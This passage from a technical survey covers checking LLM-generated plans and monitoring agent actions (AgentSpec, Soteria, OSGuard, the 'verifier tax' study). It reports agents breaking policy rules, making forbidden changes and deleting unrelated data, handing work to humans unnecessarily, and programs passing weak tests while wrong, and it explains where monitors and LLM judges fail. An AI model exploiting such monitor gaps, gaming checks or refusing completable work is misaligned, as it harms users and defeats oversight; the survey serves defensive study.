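The formula comes from counting the possible domain models. Each of the N combinations has three options for preconditions (required true, required false or neither) and three for effects, so there are at most 3²ᴺ models. If a model is too strict for more than a fraction ε of runs, the chance that all m recorded runs fit it is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). When m is as large as the formula requires, these chances add up to at most δ over all the models.

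In a small delivery domain where a truck can move, load and unload, N is 6, and 324 runs are enough for ε = δ = 5%. For the van, N is 27 and the formula gives 1,247 runs if the log records whether the van, the box or a charger is at each place, whether the van is charged, whether the box is on board, and whether the weather is dry. The weather alone accounts for about 176 of those runs, because it might matter to any of the four actions. Recording more facts makes the learned rules more cautious and increases the number of runs needed.

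In practice, learning can be much faster than the formula suggests. In tests on 12 competition domains, Juba and colleagues' program recovered the correct rules from a single run in 11 domains and from two runs in the other. But those domains contain few irrelevant facts like the weather, and the researchers stopped as soon as the learned rules matched the real ones, which a manager without the real rules couldn't do.

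The formula also assumes that future tasks resemble the recorded ones. If the log covers only the summer, the learned rules may reject most plans for winter deliveries, although any plan they accept is still safe under the assumptions. The bound also applies only to plans like those in the log, so an LLM that solves the same tasks in an unusual way may have far more than 5% of its good plans rejected.

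An incomplete model also makes it harder to interpret a planner's failure to find a plan. Suppose 90% of tasks are solvable and the learned rules are too strict for 5% of those. Out of 1,000 tasks, the planner finds no plan for the 100 unsolvable ones and for 45 solvable ones, so 31% of the "no plan" results are wrong, even if the search always finds a plan when the learned rules allow one. This calculation follows Stern and Juba's analysis of unsolvable tasks.

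### Noise, missing records and numbers

Errors in the log weaken the guarantee. Juba and colleagues expect the method can be adapted to random recording errors if the error rate is known or is the same for every fact, but the rules would then be safe only with high probability. If the rates are unknown and vary between facts, learning a safe model seems impossible, because the program can't distinguish a recording error from a real exception.

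Missing entries can also break the proof. If the log records the van's charge before each drive but not after, it never shows the charge disappearing. The program could then learn a `drive` action that leaves the van charged, and accept Plan A. A more cautious program would drop a fact from the preconditions only if the log records that fact both before and after the action used as evidence, so that any effect on the fact would show up as a change. In 2021, Juba and colleagues still listed partly observed states as future work, though they believed similar guarantees were possible when the gaps were benign enough.

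Effects that depend on circumstances need a longer log, because the program must track every combination of facts that might trigger them. Juba and colleagues suggest limiting the size of these combinations, and *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* develops that case.

For numeric quantities, the same caution means allowing an action only at values within the range where it has succeeded before. If drives have succeeded from battery levels of 55% and 90%, and the real requirement is a simple minimum or maximum, every level in between is also sufficient. A level of 50% might be sufficient, but the log doesn't prove it. Learning how driving changes the battery level is a separate problem that the argument for true-or-false facts doesn't cover.

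Aineto and Scala learn an optimistic model alongside the safe one. The optimistic model allows everything the log hasn't ruled out, and its learner can use failed runs, which a safe learner can't. A plan that passes the safe model will work, a plan that fails even the optimistic model won't, and any other plan is undecided. If the log contains only dry days, Plan B on a wet day is undecided, so it would be worth asking a driver.

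### Asking before committing

*Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* builds such questions into planning. As the previous section described, the system uses an LLM's guesses to discard candidate plans but accepts a plan only on the basis of observed facts. It works as follows:

1. An LLM proposes several plans and lists what each one needs to be true, such as a working charger at the clinic.
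2. The system picks a listed fact that nobody has observed, and a predictor estimates the probability that it is true and how uncertain this estimate is.
3. If the probability is close to 50% or the uncertainty is high, the system looks the fact up. Otherwise it records a guess.
4. The system discards every plan that expected a different answer, and repeats steps 2 and 3 until no open facts, plans or look-ups remain.
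5. A verifier tests the best remaining plan using observed facts only.

The paper calls a verifier sound if it accepts a plan only when every listed precondition is an observed fact or follows from observed facts by reliable rules, and applying the plan's effects in order leads to the goal. Taken literally, the formal definition requires only that each precondition's value be known, not that it be the value the plan needs. Step 4 makes up for this by discarding plans that a look-up has contradicted. Such a system should also discard plans that the facts observed at the start contradict.

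In the van example, if the predictor is confident that the clinic has a charger, the published algorithm records this as a guess and removes it from the list of open facts. Nobody phones the clinic to check, so the verifier rejects Plan B because the charger is only a guess. This is safe, but it can reject a plan that would have worked. Looking up any guessed preconditions of the best plan just before the final test would avoid this problem.

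### How much an answer is worth

The same approach works for the manager's three doubts, although they concern rules rather than facts about the current state. Nguyen and colleagues' translation treats each mark as a hidden fact that never changes, and somebody may be able to look it up. For Plan B, the manager needs to ask only about the charger and the signature, because the plan recharges the van whether or not driving uses up the charge. It is better to ask about the charger first, since it accounts for more of the risk. If the answers were certain to be right, a reassuring one about the charger would raise Plan B's robustness from 0.72 to 0.90, and a reassuring one about the signature would then raise it to 1.

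If each answer is wrong at most 2% of the time, then by the paper's bound, Plan B has at least a 96% chance of working after both calls. With the manager's original probabilities, the chance is about 99%, because the charger and the signature were already unlikely to cause problems.

The bound can be too optimistic when favourable answers are rare. Suppose nine chargers in ten are out of order and the person on the phone is wrong 2% of the time. Of 1,000 calls, 98 correctly report a working charger and 18 do so by mistake. The system goes ahead only after one of these 116 favourable answers, and about 16% of them are wrong. The bound applies to accepted plans only if the error rate it uses is the rate among the answers that led to acceptance.

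### Results for the asking system

The main test used ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has up to 50 steps to complete a task such as cooling an apple and putting it in the microwave. The agent can't see everything at the start. Gathering more information uses up steps and may also change the household, as when the agent opens a cupboard to see what is inside.

The system succeeded on 98.7% of tasks, compared with 98.3% for WALL-E 2.0, the strongest earlier agent. Both figures are averages over six kinds of task, and the difference is smaller than one task would make in a set of 134. The system succeeded on 88% in the first round and, by learning from its failures, reached about 98% only after three or four rounds.

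Removing parts of the system gives better evidence that the verifier helps.

| Version | Failure rate | Replanning rounds |
|---|---|---|
| full system | 2% | 3 |
| without the rule for when to look facts up | 4% | 5 |
| without the verifier | 9% | 6 |

In ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, the system used Llama 3 8B, a small and now old LLM. The system scored 61.4 on familiar kinds of task and 58.6 on unfamiliar ones. The best alternative scored 60.1 and 54.8.

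These results provide little evidence about the guarantee itself. A task can fail because the system never accepted a plan or because an accepted plan didn't work, and the paper doesn't report these failures separately. It also doesn't report how many look-ups the system made, which are the method's main overhead.

The biggest weakness is in step 1, where an LLM writes the list of preconditions. The verifier is sound only if that list is complete. If the LLM omits the signature needed for unloading, the system never checks for it, and the verifier can accept Plan B with every listed precondition confirmed.

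### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What people have to supply | What acceptance means if the assumptions hold | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
| robustness | marks on the doubtful rules, with probabilities | the plan works with probability R | heavy calculation, and weights that are often guesses |
| safe action model | complete records of successful runs | the plan works | false rejection of anything outside past experience |
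| asking first | correct rules, a full list of preconditions, and a reliable way to look facts up | the plan works with probability at least 1 minus the summed error rates | time, and look-ups that may change the situation |

Robustness suits a manager who knows which parts of the model are in doubt but can't check them before the van leaves. Of the three approaches, only this one allows a plan with a known risk, which may be acceptable for a routine delivery but not for urgently needed medicine. A safe action model makes sense when the same few actions recur often and a failure would have serious consequences. Asking is usually best when a phone call can resolve the doubt.

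The methods also work together. A log of past runs can show which rules are still undecided, a robustness calculation can show which of those matter most to a particular plan, and the manager can then ask about them. Monitoring each action during execution, which the next section covers, can catch some of the remaining problems.

All three methods depend on the vocabulary, the set of facts that the domain model or the log can express. Suppose a van can't complete the trip on one charge in freezing weather, and the vocabulary doesn't include temperature. If nothing else is uncertain, Plan B works in every completion and gets a robustness of 1, because no completion includes the effect of cold. The asking system can't ask about temperature either, as noted in the previous section.

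The safe learner fails in the same way, although it requires less foresight than the others. Because the log recorded the weather, the program was cautious about it without anyone having to suspect that rain might matter. If the log had left the weather out, the learned rules would have allowed driving in the rain after the first dry run. A manager who relies on this method should therefore log anything that might plausibly matter, even though each extra fact means more deliveries before the checker stops rejecting good plans.

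## Checking actions while the plan is being carried out

A verifier that approves Plan B at eight in the morning relies on what people knew about the clinic at eight. The approval may no longer hold when the van arrives if the world has changed, for instance because another van is parked at the charger, or if an action has an unexpected result, as when the driver plugs in and no power comes. If the agent chooses each step only after seeing the result of the last one, there is no complete plan to check at eight.

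Many LLM agents choose their steps as they go. In *As Expected?*, Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026) call such agents reactive executors and compare them with batched executors, which write several actions at once. Batching saves computation because the LLM reads the task and the history once per batch instead of once per action, but the later actions in a batch may no longer suit the situation when the agent reaches them. In one example from a simulated laboratory, an LLM planned to put a glass cup in an oven, switch the oven on and wait. The first step failed because the oven was closed, but the batched agent still switched the oven on and waited.

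### Before, during and after

| When the check happens | What it can catch | What it can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| before the first action, on the whole plan | an impossible step, a missing step, a plan that ends short of the goal | anything that changes later, and steps that nobody has chosen yet |
| just before each action | an action that the rules forbid in the current situation | a dead end further on, and an unexpected result |
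| just after each action | a result that differs from the prediction | harm that the action has already done, and changes that nobody observes |

In the survey by Dantas and colleagues, 15 of the 38 studies check before execution and eight check during it. Another six examine the record of a run after it ends, which can improve the next run but can't prevent harm in the one examined. A check just before each action uses much more recent information than a check made at eight o'clock, but the charger could still fail between the check and the moment the driver plugs in.

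### How permitted actions can lead to a dead end

The clinic manager required the van to charge only in a slot it has booked. Suppose the clinic's software accepts bookings only from the depot computer, and the van leaves without a booking. A monitor tests each action against the current state.

| Proposed action | What the monitor tests | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| load | van and box in the same place | allowed |
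| drive to the clinic | van charged | allowed |
| unload | box in the van | allowed |
| charge | slot booked | **blocked** |
| drive to the depot | van charged | **blocked** |

Each check gives the correct result, but the van ends up stranded, able only to load and unload the box. Checking the whole plan before departure would have shown that the charging step would fail, while the van was still at the depot and could book a slot.

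The monitor asks whether an action is possible now. To avoid dead ends, it would also have to ask whether the goal can still be reached afterwards, which is the planning problem itself and can be very hard. A stored plan makes this much easier. If the rest of the plan is valid from the current state, then the goal is still within reach according to the domain model M, and an ordinary plan checker can confirm this quickly. A careful execution loop therefore looks like this:

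```
repeat until the observed state meets the goal:
    s = the state observed now
    if the rest of the plan is not valid from s:
        replan, ask or stop
    expected = the state that M predicts after the next action
    carry out the next action
    if the new observed state differs from expected:
        replan, ask or stop
```

For a plan of T actions, this takes at most T(T + 1)/2 action tests, or 210 for a plan of 20 actions. The loop can't help a purely reactive agent, which has no remaining planned actions to test.

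### Monitors that follow written rules

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for monitoring rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, conditions to check and a response. Their main example concerns an agent that can transfer money. Before any transfer, the monitor checks whether the recipient is a family member, and if not, it asks the user to confirm. A rule in the same notation could keep the van out of its dead end:

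```
rule @book_before_leaving
trigger drive
check
    at_depot
    !slot_booked
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Besides asking the user, the monitor can tell an LLM to reconsider, carry out a predefined action, or stop the agent.

In tests, AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe actions by agents that run code, all the hazardous actions in a set of robot tasks, and every traffic violation in the driving scenarios. Each check took milliseconds. But AgentSpec lets an action through when no rule applies to it, so whoever writes the rules has to foresee each hazard. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules for the robot tasks, they caught only 71% of the hazardous actions, though 96% of the actions they flagged were hazardous. Its rules for the driving scenarios prevented violations in five of eight cases.

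Robots often need rules about the order of their actions. Dantas and colleagues describe VerifyLLM, a system for household robots that checks a task plan against temporal-logic constraints before the robot moves. An LLM, prompted with worked examples, checks the plan through a sliding window for missing prerequisites and redundant or misplaced actions. A window of five actions worked best, but it is too short for rules that link distant steps, such as one requiring the robot to switch off a stove it lit 20 actions earlier. An automaton like those described earlier does not have this limit, because its current mode records which requirements are still unmet.

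Another system in the survey, ProbGuard, learns from past runs how situations tend to follow one another, then estimates the chance that the current one will lead to a violation. In driving tests, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms. In household tasks, it cut unsafe behaviour by about 65%, while the agent still completed 80% of the tasks. It needs records of many earlier runs in the same domain, and its warnings are only probabilistic.

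### Soteria

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, November 2026) combines a proof about the whole plan with a monitor that tests each action. The system is for LLM agents that use software tools, such as an airline's booking system.

The rules come in two kinds. A tool contract covers a single call. A payment tool, for example, may require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and promise to return a confirmation number. A policy specification covers the order of calls and the flow of data between them. One airline rule forbids cancelling a reservation if the passenger has already flown part of it. As a formula, it is roughly

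for every call c that cancels a reservation, there is an earlier call c′ that checks the same reservation and confirms that no flight has been flown

Another rule requires the refund amount to come from a reservation the agent has looked up, so the LLM can't make it up. An LLM drafts the contracts and rules from the company's documents, and people then correct them by going through the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks and produced 98 rules in total.

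For each request, the LLM writes a plan with branches. To handle a cancellation, it might look up the reservation, calculate how long ago the customer booked, cancel if it was at most 24 hours ago, and otherwise refuse. The verifier Dafny then tries to prove three properties before the agent calls any tool. Let Σ(s) stand for everything known about the plan's data when execution reaches step s.

**Every call meets its contract.** If the plan calls tool a at step s under condition g, Dafny has to prove

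Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ the precondition of a

**The plan can't get stuck.** Every step must be reachable, and if the branches at step s have conditions g₁, …, gₙ, at least one must always be true:

Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ

A plan with one branch for bookings under 24 hours old and another for bookings over 24 hours old fails this test, because neither branch covers a booking that is exactly 24 hours old.

**Every path obeys the policy.** The proof logs the calls along each path and tests them against the rules at every point where the plan can end. The cancellation plan above fails because it never checks whether the passenger has flown.

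If a proof fails, the LLM gets the reason and tries again, up to eight times. It can also build its plan from smaller ones that Dafny has already verified, such as a standard refund procedure. With these, 65 of 68 plans passed within the limit, compared with 38 of 60 without them. When no plan passes completely, Soteria carries out the best partly verified one and relies on the monitor.

The monitor is necessary in any case, because the LLM that carries out the plan may depart from it. Before each call, the monitor tests the tool's precondition and checks whether adding the call to the log of real calls would break a rule. Suppose the LLM tries to cancel a reservation without checking for flown flights. The monitor finds no such check in the log, blocks the call and reports which check is missing. The LLM then makes the check, and if no flights have been flown, the monitor allows the cancellation.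 Some rules require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it. The monitor can't enforce these by blocking the first action, so the proof has to show that every successful path includes the second, and the monitor checks at the end for required actions that weren't taken.

After each call, the monitor also compares the result with the tool's contract. If they don't match, Soteria aborts the run, because the proof depends on the contracts being true. This check tests the written rules directly against actual results, but it covers only the facts that a contract mentions.

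### What Soteria's results show

He et al. tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four LLMs. The airline and retail tasks come from τ²-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer under a written policy. The Toolathlon tasks are long jobs with files and documents. The table shows the share of tasks completed without breaking a rule. Each cell gives the best result from four alternatives (an unguarded LLM, an LLM judge for each action, AgentSpec and another rule-based monitor), then Soteria's result.

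| LLM | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50% → 60% | 20% → 35% | 2% → 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% → 62% | 39% → 46% | 2% → 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% → 70% | 32% → 56% | 5% → 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% → 88% | 47% → 90% | 12% → 19% |

Soteria broke no rules in any of these runs, but He and colleagues counted violations using the same rules that the monitor enforces. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The absence of violations shows that the monitor enforces its rules, but it doesn't measure compliance with policy requirements that the rules leave out.

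The Toolathlon scores depend heavily on the rules too. Unguarded, Opus 4.6 completed 30% of those tasks, compared with 19% with Soteria, but it broke a rule in most of them. Some of those rules, such as reading every file back after writing it, are sensible precautions, but breaking them may do no harm.

Soteria's gain over AgentSpec in completed tasks is also uncertain for GPT-5.4-mini, the weakest of the four LLMs. In five repeat runs of the airline tasks, with only three planning retries, Soteria completed an average of 50.8% of tasks and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals, while the unguarded LLM completed 35.2%. The much larger gains with Haiku and Opus are unlikely to be due to chance, though the researchers ran those tests only once.

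When He and colleagues added Soteria's parts one at a time, the proof alone raised GPT-5.4-mini's airline score only from 44% to 46% and left Gemini 3 Flash's at 32%. Adding the ready-made sub-plans brought the scores to 50% and 38%, and adding the monitor brought them to 60% and 62%. The monitor therefore seems to account for most of the improvement. However, they never tested the monitor without a verified plan, and having a plan that shows the LLM what to do next may be what lets it recover when the monitor blocks an action.

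In conversations, Soteria makes a new plan at every turn, which is expensive. An airline task with Opus 4.6 cost about $0.80, compared with $0.32 for the unguarded LLM. On Toolathlon, where one plan was enough, Soteria cost less than half as much as the unguarded LLM because it wasted fewer steps.

### The "verifier tax"

An earlier study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), appears to contradict these results. It found that blocking bad actions hardly ever led to a safely completed task. It tested two small open-weight LLMs, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench.

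One experiment compared three designs. In the first, the LLM acts without any check. The second adds a planner and a verifier that checks for general mistakes before each action. In the third, the verifier also has the company's policy rules. If the verifier rejects a proposed action, the LLM can revise it. Three runs of every combination gave 2,970 episodes.

Sah and colleagues split the completed tasks into two groups:

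success rate = safe success rate + unsafe success rate

An unsafe success is a task where the database ends up in the correct state, but the agent breaks a rule along the way, for example by skipping a confirmation or relying on details nobody supplied. Each cell below shows all completed tasks, with safe successes in brackets.

| LLM and tasks | No verifier | General verifier | Verifier with policy rules |
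|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% (0.0%) | 25.3% (0.7%) | 23.3% (0.0%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% (0.0%) | 20.0% (0.0%) | 21.5% (0.6%) |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% (0.7%) | 26.0% (5.3%) | 25.3% (4.7%) |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% (2.6%) | 5.5% (4.4%) | 5.5% (2.9%) |

Safe success was below 5% in 11 of the 12 settings, even though the verifier intercepted up to 94% of the forbidden actions. Allowing more turns wouldn't have helped much. In a separate test on the retail tasks, raising the limit from 15 to 30 turns increased GPT-OSS-20B's success rate from 3.2% to 5.2%, and raising it to 80 brought no further improvement.

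In the table, safe success was never higher without a verifier, and with GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks it rose from 0.7% to about 5% with one. These results don't support Dantas and colleagues' claim that enforcement reduces safe success, for which they cite the study but give their lowest certainty rating. The verifier did clearly increase computation, as the designs with a planner and verifier processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

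The study also doesn't test a sound checker. The same LLM served as planner, agent and verifier, so its verdicts carried no guarantee. If the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, the system carried out the last one anyway, so even a rejection didn't guarantee that an action would be blocked. This rule had little effect on the results. It applied in only 28 episodes, and when the researchers recalculated the results as if those episodes had stopped instead, only one success disappeared.

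The interception figure comes from GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, yet an audit found a violation in 93.7% of that LLM's retail episodes. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the audit and the verifier counted different things as violations.

If a sound monitor enforced the same rules and never gave way, there would by definition be no unsafe successes. It would then matter how many of them became safe successes and how many became failures. Sah and colleagues' results suggest that small LLMs are bad at finding a permitted alternative, since they failed after nearly 85% of interventions. Soteria's results suggest that stronger LLMs with a verified plan can often find one. The two studies used different LLMs, rules and versions of the benchmark, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference is due to the checker.

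### When the monitor is itself an LLM

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) collected 324 single actions for agents that operate a desktop computer and asked LLMs whether each was allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was right 79.9% of the time.

This LLM then decided whether to approve actions in 45 complete tasks. The instructions were harmless, but each task contained a trap. In one, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, and the quickest way also deletes the history of other sites.

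| | Completed safely | Completed unsafely | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent alone | 62.2% | 37.8% | – |
| agent with the LLM monitor | 62.2% | 33.3% | 4.4% |

The monitor changed the outcome of three tasks. It made one unsafe result safe, stopped another unsafe run, and stopped a run that would have been fine. Unlike Sah and colleagues, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan ended a run after three blocked proposals, so actions that went ahead after a block didn't cause the poor result.

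The kinds of action in the first test help explain why the monitor scored 79.9% on single actions but had almost no effect on tasks. It made no mistakes on actions from ordinary tasks, but was right only half the time on actions from the tasks with traps. Those actions look like progress, and the monitor has the same trouble as the agent noticing what is wrong with them. Newer LLMs may well do better at both.

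A monitor can also fail because it doesn't receive the facts it needs. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 episodes of the τ²-bench airline and retail tasks. Without safeguards, agents made a forbidden change to the database in 11.1% of episodes. Im added three safeguards: a check of the evidence before each change, a request to correct rejected changes, and a handover to a person when no permitted path remained. None of them reduced forbidden changes significantly. In the episodes Im traced, the safeguards worked from a summary that left out the status of the order and whether the customer had proved their identity, so they rejected valid requests.

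Checking afterwards with an LLM wasn't reliable either. People confirmed 11 forbidden changes in a sample of 120 episodes. An LLM judge that read the transcripts missed 10 or 11 of these changes, depending on what it was given, and a stronger judge missed six. With the policy document, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also rejected most of the correct episodes. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one had occurred. But Im determined whether a task called for a change from the benchmark's answer key, which a real service wouldn't have.

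### Comparing what happened with what should have happened

An action can obey every rule and still go wrong, so in November 2026 Zhu and colleagues proposed having the LLM write down what it expects from each action. The LLM plans up to five actions at a time, each with a short expectation such as "The oven is now closed." After each action, a program compares the expectation with the observation. The agent continues if they match; otherwise it discards the remaining actions and plans again from the current situation. Actions that only gather information, such as looking into a cupboard, have no expectation. After one of these, the agent replans any remaining steps, because it wrote them without the new information.

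For text, the comparison measures how similar the two descriptions are in meaning. For images, an LLM that can process pictures judges whether they match. In a sample of 300 comparisons for each test environment, at least 96% of the matches reported by the text method were real, compared with 89% for images.

The researchers tested the method in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the simulated household and laboratory from the previous section, and in EB-Habitat, where a robot uses camera images to do household jobs. Scores are out of 100 and averaged over several LLMs. The figure in brackets is the token cost, weighted by price, relative to choosing one action at a time.

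| Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | EB-Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| one action at a time | 88.8 (1.00) | 89.4 (1.00) | 66.9 (1.00) |
| batches without comparison | 83.6 (0.57) | 82.6 (0.41) | 56.6 (0.38) |
| batches with comparison | 88.6 (0.65) | 88.9 (0.69) | 67.8 (0.71) |

Comparing expectations with results recovered nearly everything that batching had lost, at 29% to 35% less than the full price. A cheaper version that replanned only when the environment reported a failure scored four to five points lower in the two text environments, so some important mismatches must occur without an error message.

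A checker with a domain model has already calculated the state expected after each action, so no separate prediction is needed. If the rules omit that driving uses up the charge, the checker predicts that the van will be charged when it reaches the clinic. The driver sees from the battery gauge that it isn't, and learns that the van needs charging before the trip home. Replanning with the same faulty rules isn't enough to prevent the next mistake, so someone should also correct the rules.

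Zhu and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the comparison. An action can have exactly the expected result and still be part of a bad strategy. The comparison also happens after the action, so an action that could have irreversible effects, such as a payment or a broken glass, needs to be checked beforehand.

### Replanning, asking and stopping

When a monitor blocks an action or a result is unexpected, the agent can look for another plan, ask a person or stop.

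Replanning has to start from the current state, not the original one, and the new plan needs a full check, since the obvious way around one obstacle may lead to another. The monitor's message should identify the broken rule and, where possible, the missing step, as Soteria's does. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, a system that restricts the LLM's output as it writes, so that it produces a permitted action instead of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, this raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and the share of tasks completed from 66.1% to 70.6%.

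Attempts should be limited, and the limit can be low. In Sah and colleagues' study, over 95% of rejections were followed by a proposal that passed. In each of the 28 episodes that reached the three-attempt limit, all three rejections had the same reason. A fourth attempt is unlikely to help when the same reason keeps recurring.

Asking a person makes sense when they know something the agent doesn't or can do something it can't. The agent has no permitted way to book a slot for the van stuck at the clinic, but the depot manager can book one in a minute. A person can also decide that a rule is too strict. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes a procedure for this in OpenShell, software that confines an agent to a restricted environment. When OpenShell denies a network request, the agent can draft a narrow change to the rules, and a developer outside that environment approves or rejects it.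 The developer approves the exact rule and treats the agent's explanation only as background. This is a good general principle because an LLM can write a persuasive argument for a bad exception.

Stopping is the right choice if no permitted plan exists and nobody can help in time, but it can still be unsafe. A van that halts in a junction is in more danger than one that continues to the next lay-by, and an agent that stops between cancelling a booking and refunding it leaves the customer with no booking and no refund. The plan's author should therefore decide in advance where the agent may stop. In Soteria's cancellation procedure, every path must end with the reservation either cancelled or unchanged.

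Agents can also stop too soon. In the retail tasks, an unguarded Opus 4.6 often collected everything it needed and then handed the customer to a human. It made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that called for one. A service that counts only broken rules would record those handovers as successes, so it should also count the requests that the agent could have completed but handed over.

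## Estimating how often an accepted plan is wrong

Monitoring catches some failures on the road, but the clinic's manager also wants to know beforehand how many accepted plans will fail. That number depends on both how often the LLM writes good plans and how often the checker makes mistakes.

### The acceptance formula

Call a plan good if it would succeed in the world and bad if it would fail. The calculation needs three rates:

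- p is the share of the LLM's plans that are good.
- a, the false-acceptance rate, is the share of bad plans that the checker accepts.
- b, the false-rejection rate, is the share of good plans that the checker rejects.

Out of all the LLM's plans, a share p(1 − b) are good and pass the check, and a share (1 − p)a are bad and pass anyway. The chance that an accepted plan is good is therefore

p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a]

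Suppose the checker accepts 10% of bad plans and rejects 5% of good ones. The table shows the results of checking 1,000 plans for a task where 30% of the LLM's plans are good, and 1,000 for a harder task where 2% are.

| | p = 0.30 | p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| good plans | 300 | 20 |
| good plans accepted | 285 | 19 |
| bad plans | 700 | 980 |
| bad plans accepted | 70 | 98 |
| share of accepted plans that are good | 80% | 16% |

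The checker is the same in both columns, but good plans are so rare on the harder task that the tenth of bad plans it wrongly accepts outnumber them. The same problem arises in screening for rare diseases, where most positive results can be false alarms even if the test is fairly accurate.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the number of good plans for each bad one. Acceptance multiplies these odds by (1 − b)/a, which is 9.5 here. For 99% of accepted plans to be good, a would have to fall to about 0.4% on the easier task and 0.02% on the harder one. Reducing b has little effect. Even with no false rejections, the share of accepted plans that are good on the easier task would rise only from 80% to 81%.

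If a is zero, every accepted plan is good, however bad the LLM is at planning. A sound checker has an a of zero when the domain model meets the four premises for safe acceptance. When the rules have a gap, a depends on which bad plans the LLM tends to write. For example, if the rules omit that driving uses up the charge, the checker accepts Plan A but still rejects a plan that unloads the box before loading it. If nine in ten of the LLM's bad plans resemble Plan A, a is about 0.9, but if only one in ten does, it is about 0.1. Because a depends on both the checker and the LLM, a value measured with one LLM may be wrong for another.

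### Why more attempts don't make an accepted plan safer

A generate-and-test loop returns the first plan that passes. Let s = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a be the chance that a single attempt passes. If the attempts are independent, the loop returns a good plan within N attempts with probability

[p(1 − b) / s] × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

The first factor is the acceptance formula, which doesn't contain N. The second is the chance that at least one plan passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the same result for a system that chooses at random among the accepted answers, and calls the first factor the precision ceiling.

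On the harder task above, one attempt gives a good plan 2% of the time, a bad plan 10% of the time and no plan 88% of the time. With 50 attempts, the loop almost always returns a plan, but 84% of the time it is a bad one. Allowing more attempts gets the manager a plan more often, but doesn't change the chance that a returned plan is bad.

When tasks differ in difficulty, extra attempts can increase the share of accepted plans that are wrong. The next table assumes 1,000 easy tasks with p = 0.80, 1,000 hard tasks with p = 0.02, and the same checker as before.

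| Attempts allowed | Good plan returned | Bad plan returned | No plan | Share of accepted plans that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 779 | 118 | 1,103 | 87% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 414 | 537 | 72% |
| 10 | 1,090 | 622 | 288 | 64% |
| 50 | 1,136 | 862 | 2 | 57% |

Almost all the easy tasks are finished after a few attempts, so later attempts go to the hard ones, where most accepted plans are bad. Raising the limit from 10 to 50 attempts adds 46 good plans and 240 bad ones.

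These calculations don't apply directly to a loop with feedback, which may raise p but also steers the LLM towards whatever the checker accepts.

### Resampling code against limited tests

The best measurements of this effect come from programming, where a program can pass all its unit tests and still be wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each has its original tests and a much larger set of tests that other researchers added later. The paper uses the original tests as the verifier and the larger set of tests to decide whether an accepted program is correct. It collects at least 200 programs from each LLM per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

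One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off their decimals. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed.

Programs from weaker LLMs were more likely to be wrong after passing the tests. For several LLMs, accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so these LLMs could not have matched that accuracy with any number of attempts. Most of the difference came from tasks with poor tests.

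Stroebl and colleagues then scored each correct program as 1, returning nothing as 0, and each wrong program as a penalty. They did not penalize computing. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four LLMs in the main comparison, all from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. At smaller penalties, the best limit varied widely between LLMs, and the researchers could not explain why.

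They also describe a simplified calculation with only easy and hard tasks, using rates they observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. 58% of the tasks are easy. The LLM gets easy tasks right 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard, as the table shows.

| Attempt, if all earlier ones failed the tests | Chance that the task is easy | Correct program passes | Wrong program passes |
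|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 17% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 21% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the third attempt isn't worth making. If a wrong program does ten times as much harm, even the first attempt isn't worth making.

### Dividing a budget between sampling and checking

In an October 2026 study, Iyengar examines how to allocate a fixed computing budget, using published outputs from 26 LLMs and 175 software agents on seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. The method, SPLIT, starts with a pilot in which the correct verdicts are known, usually 32 answers per task on half of the tasks. It uses the pilot to estimate how difficult the tasks are and how often the checker errs, then calculates how many answers to request, from which LLMs, and how much checking to do.

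On the other half of the tasks, SPLIT's choices came within about 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule that Iyengar tried lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. For example, always using the strongest LLM lost about 12 points on a mathematics benchmark, because the smallest budgets didn't cover even one of its answers.

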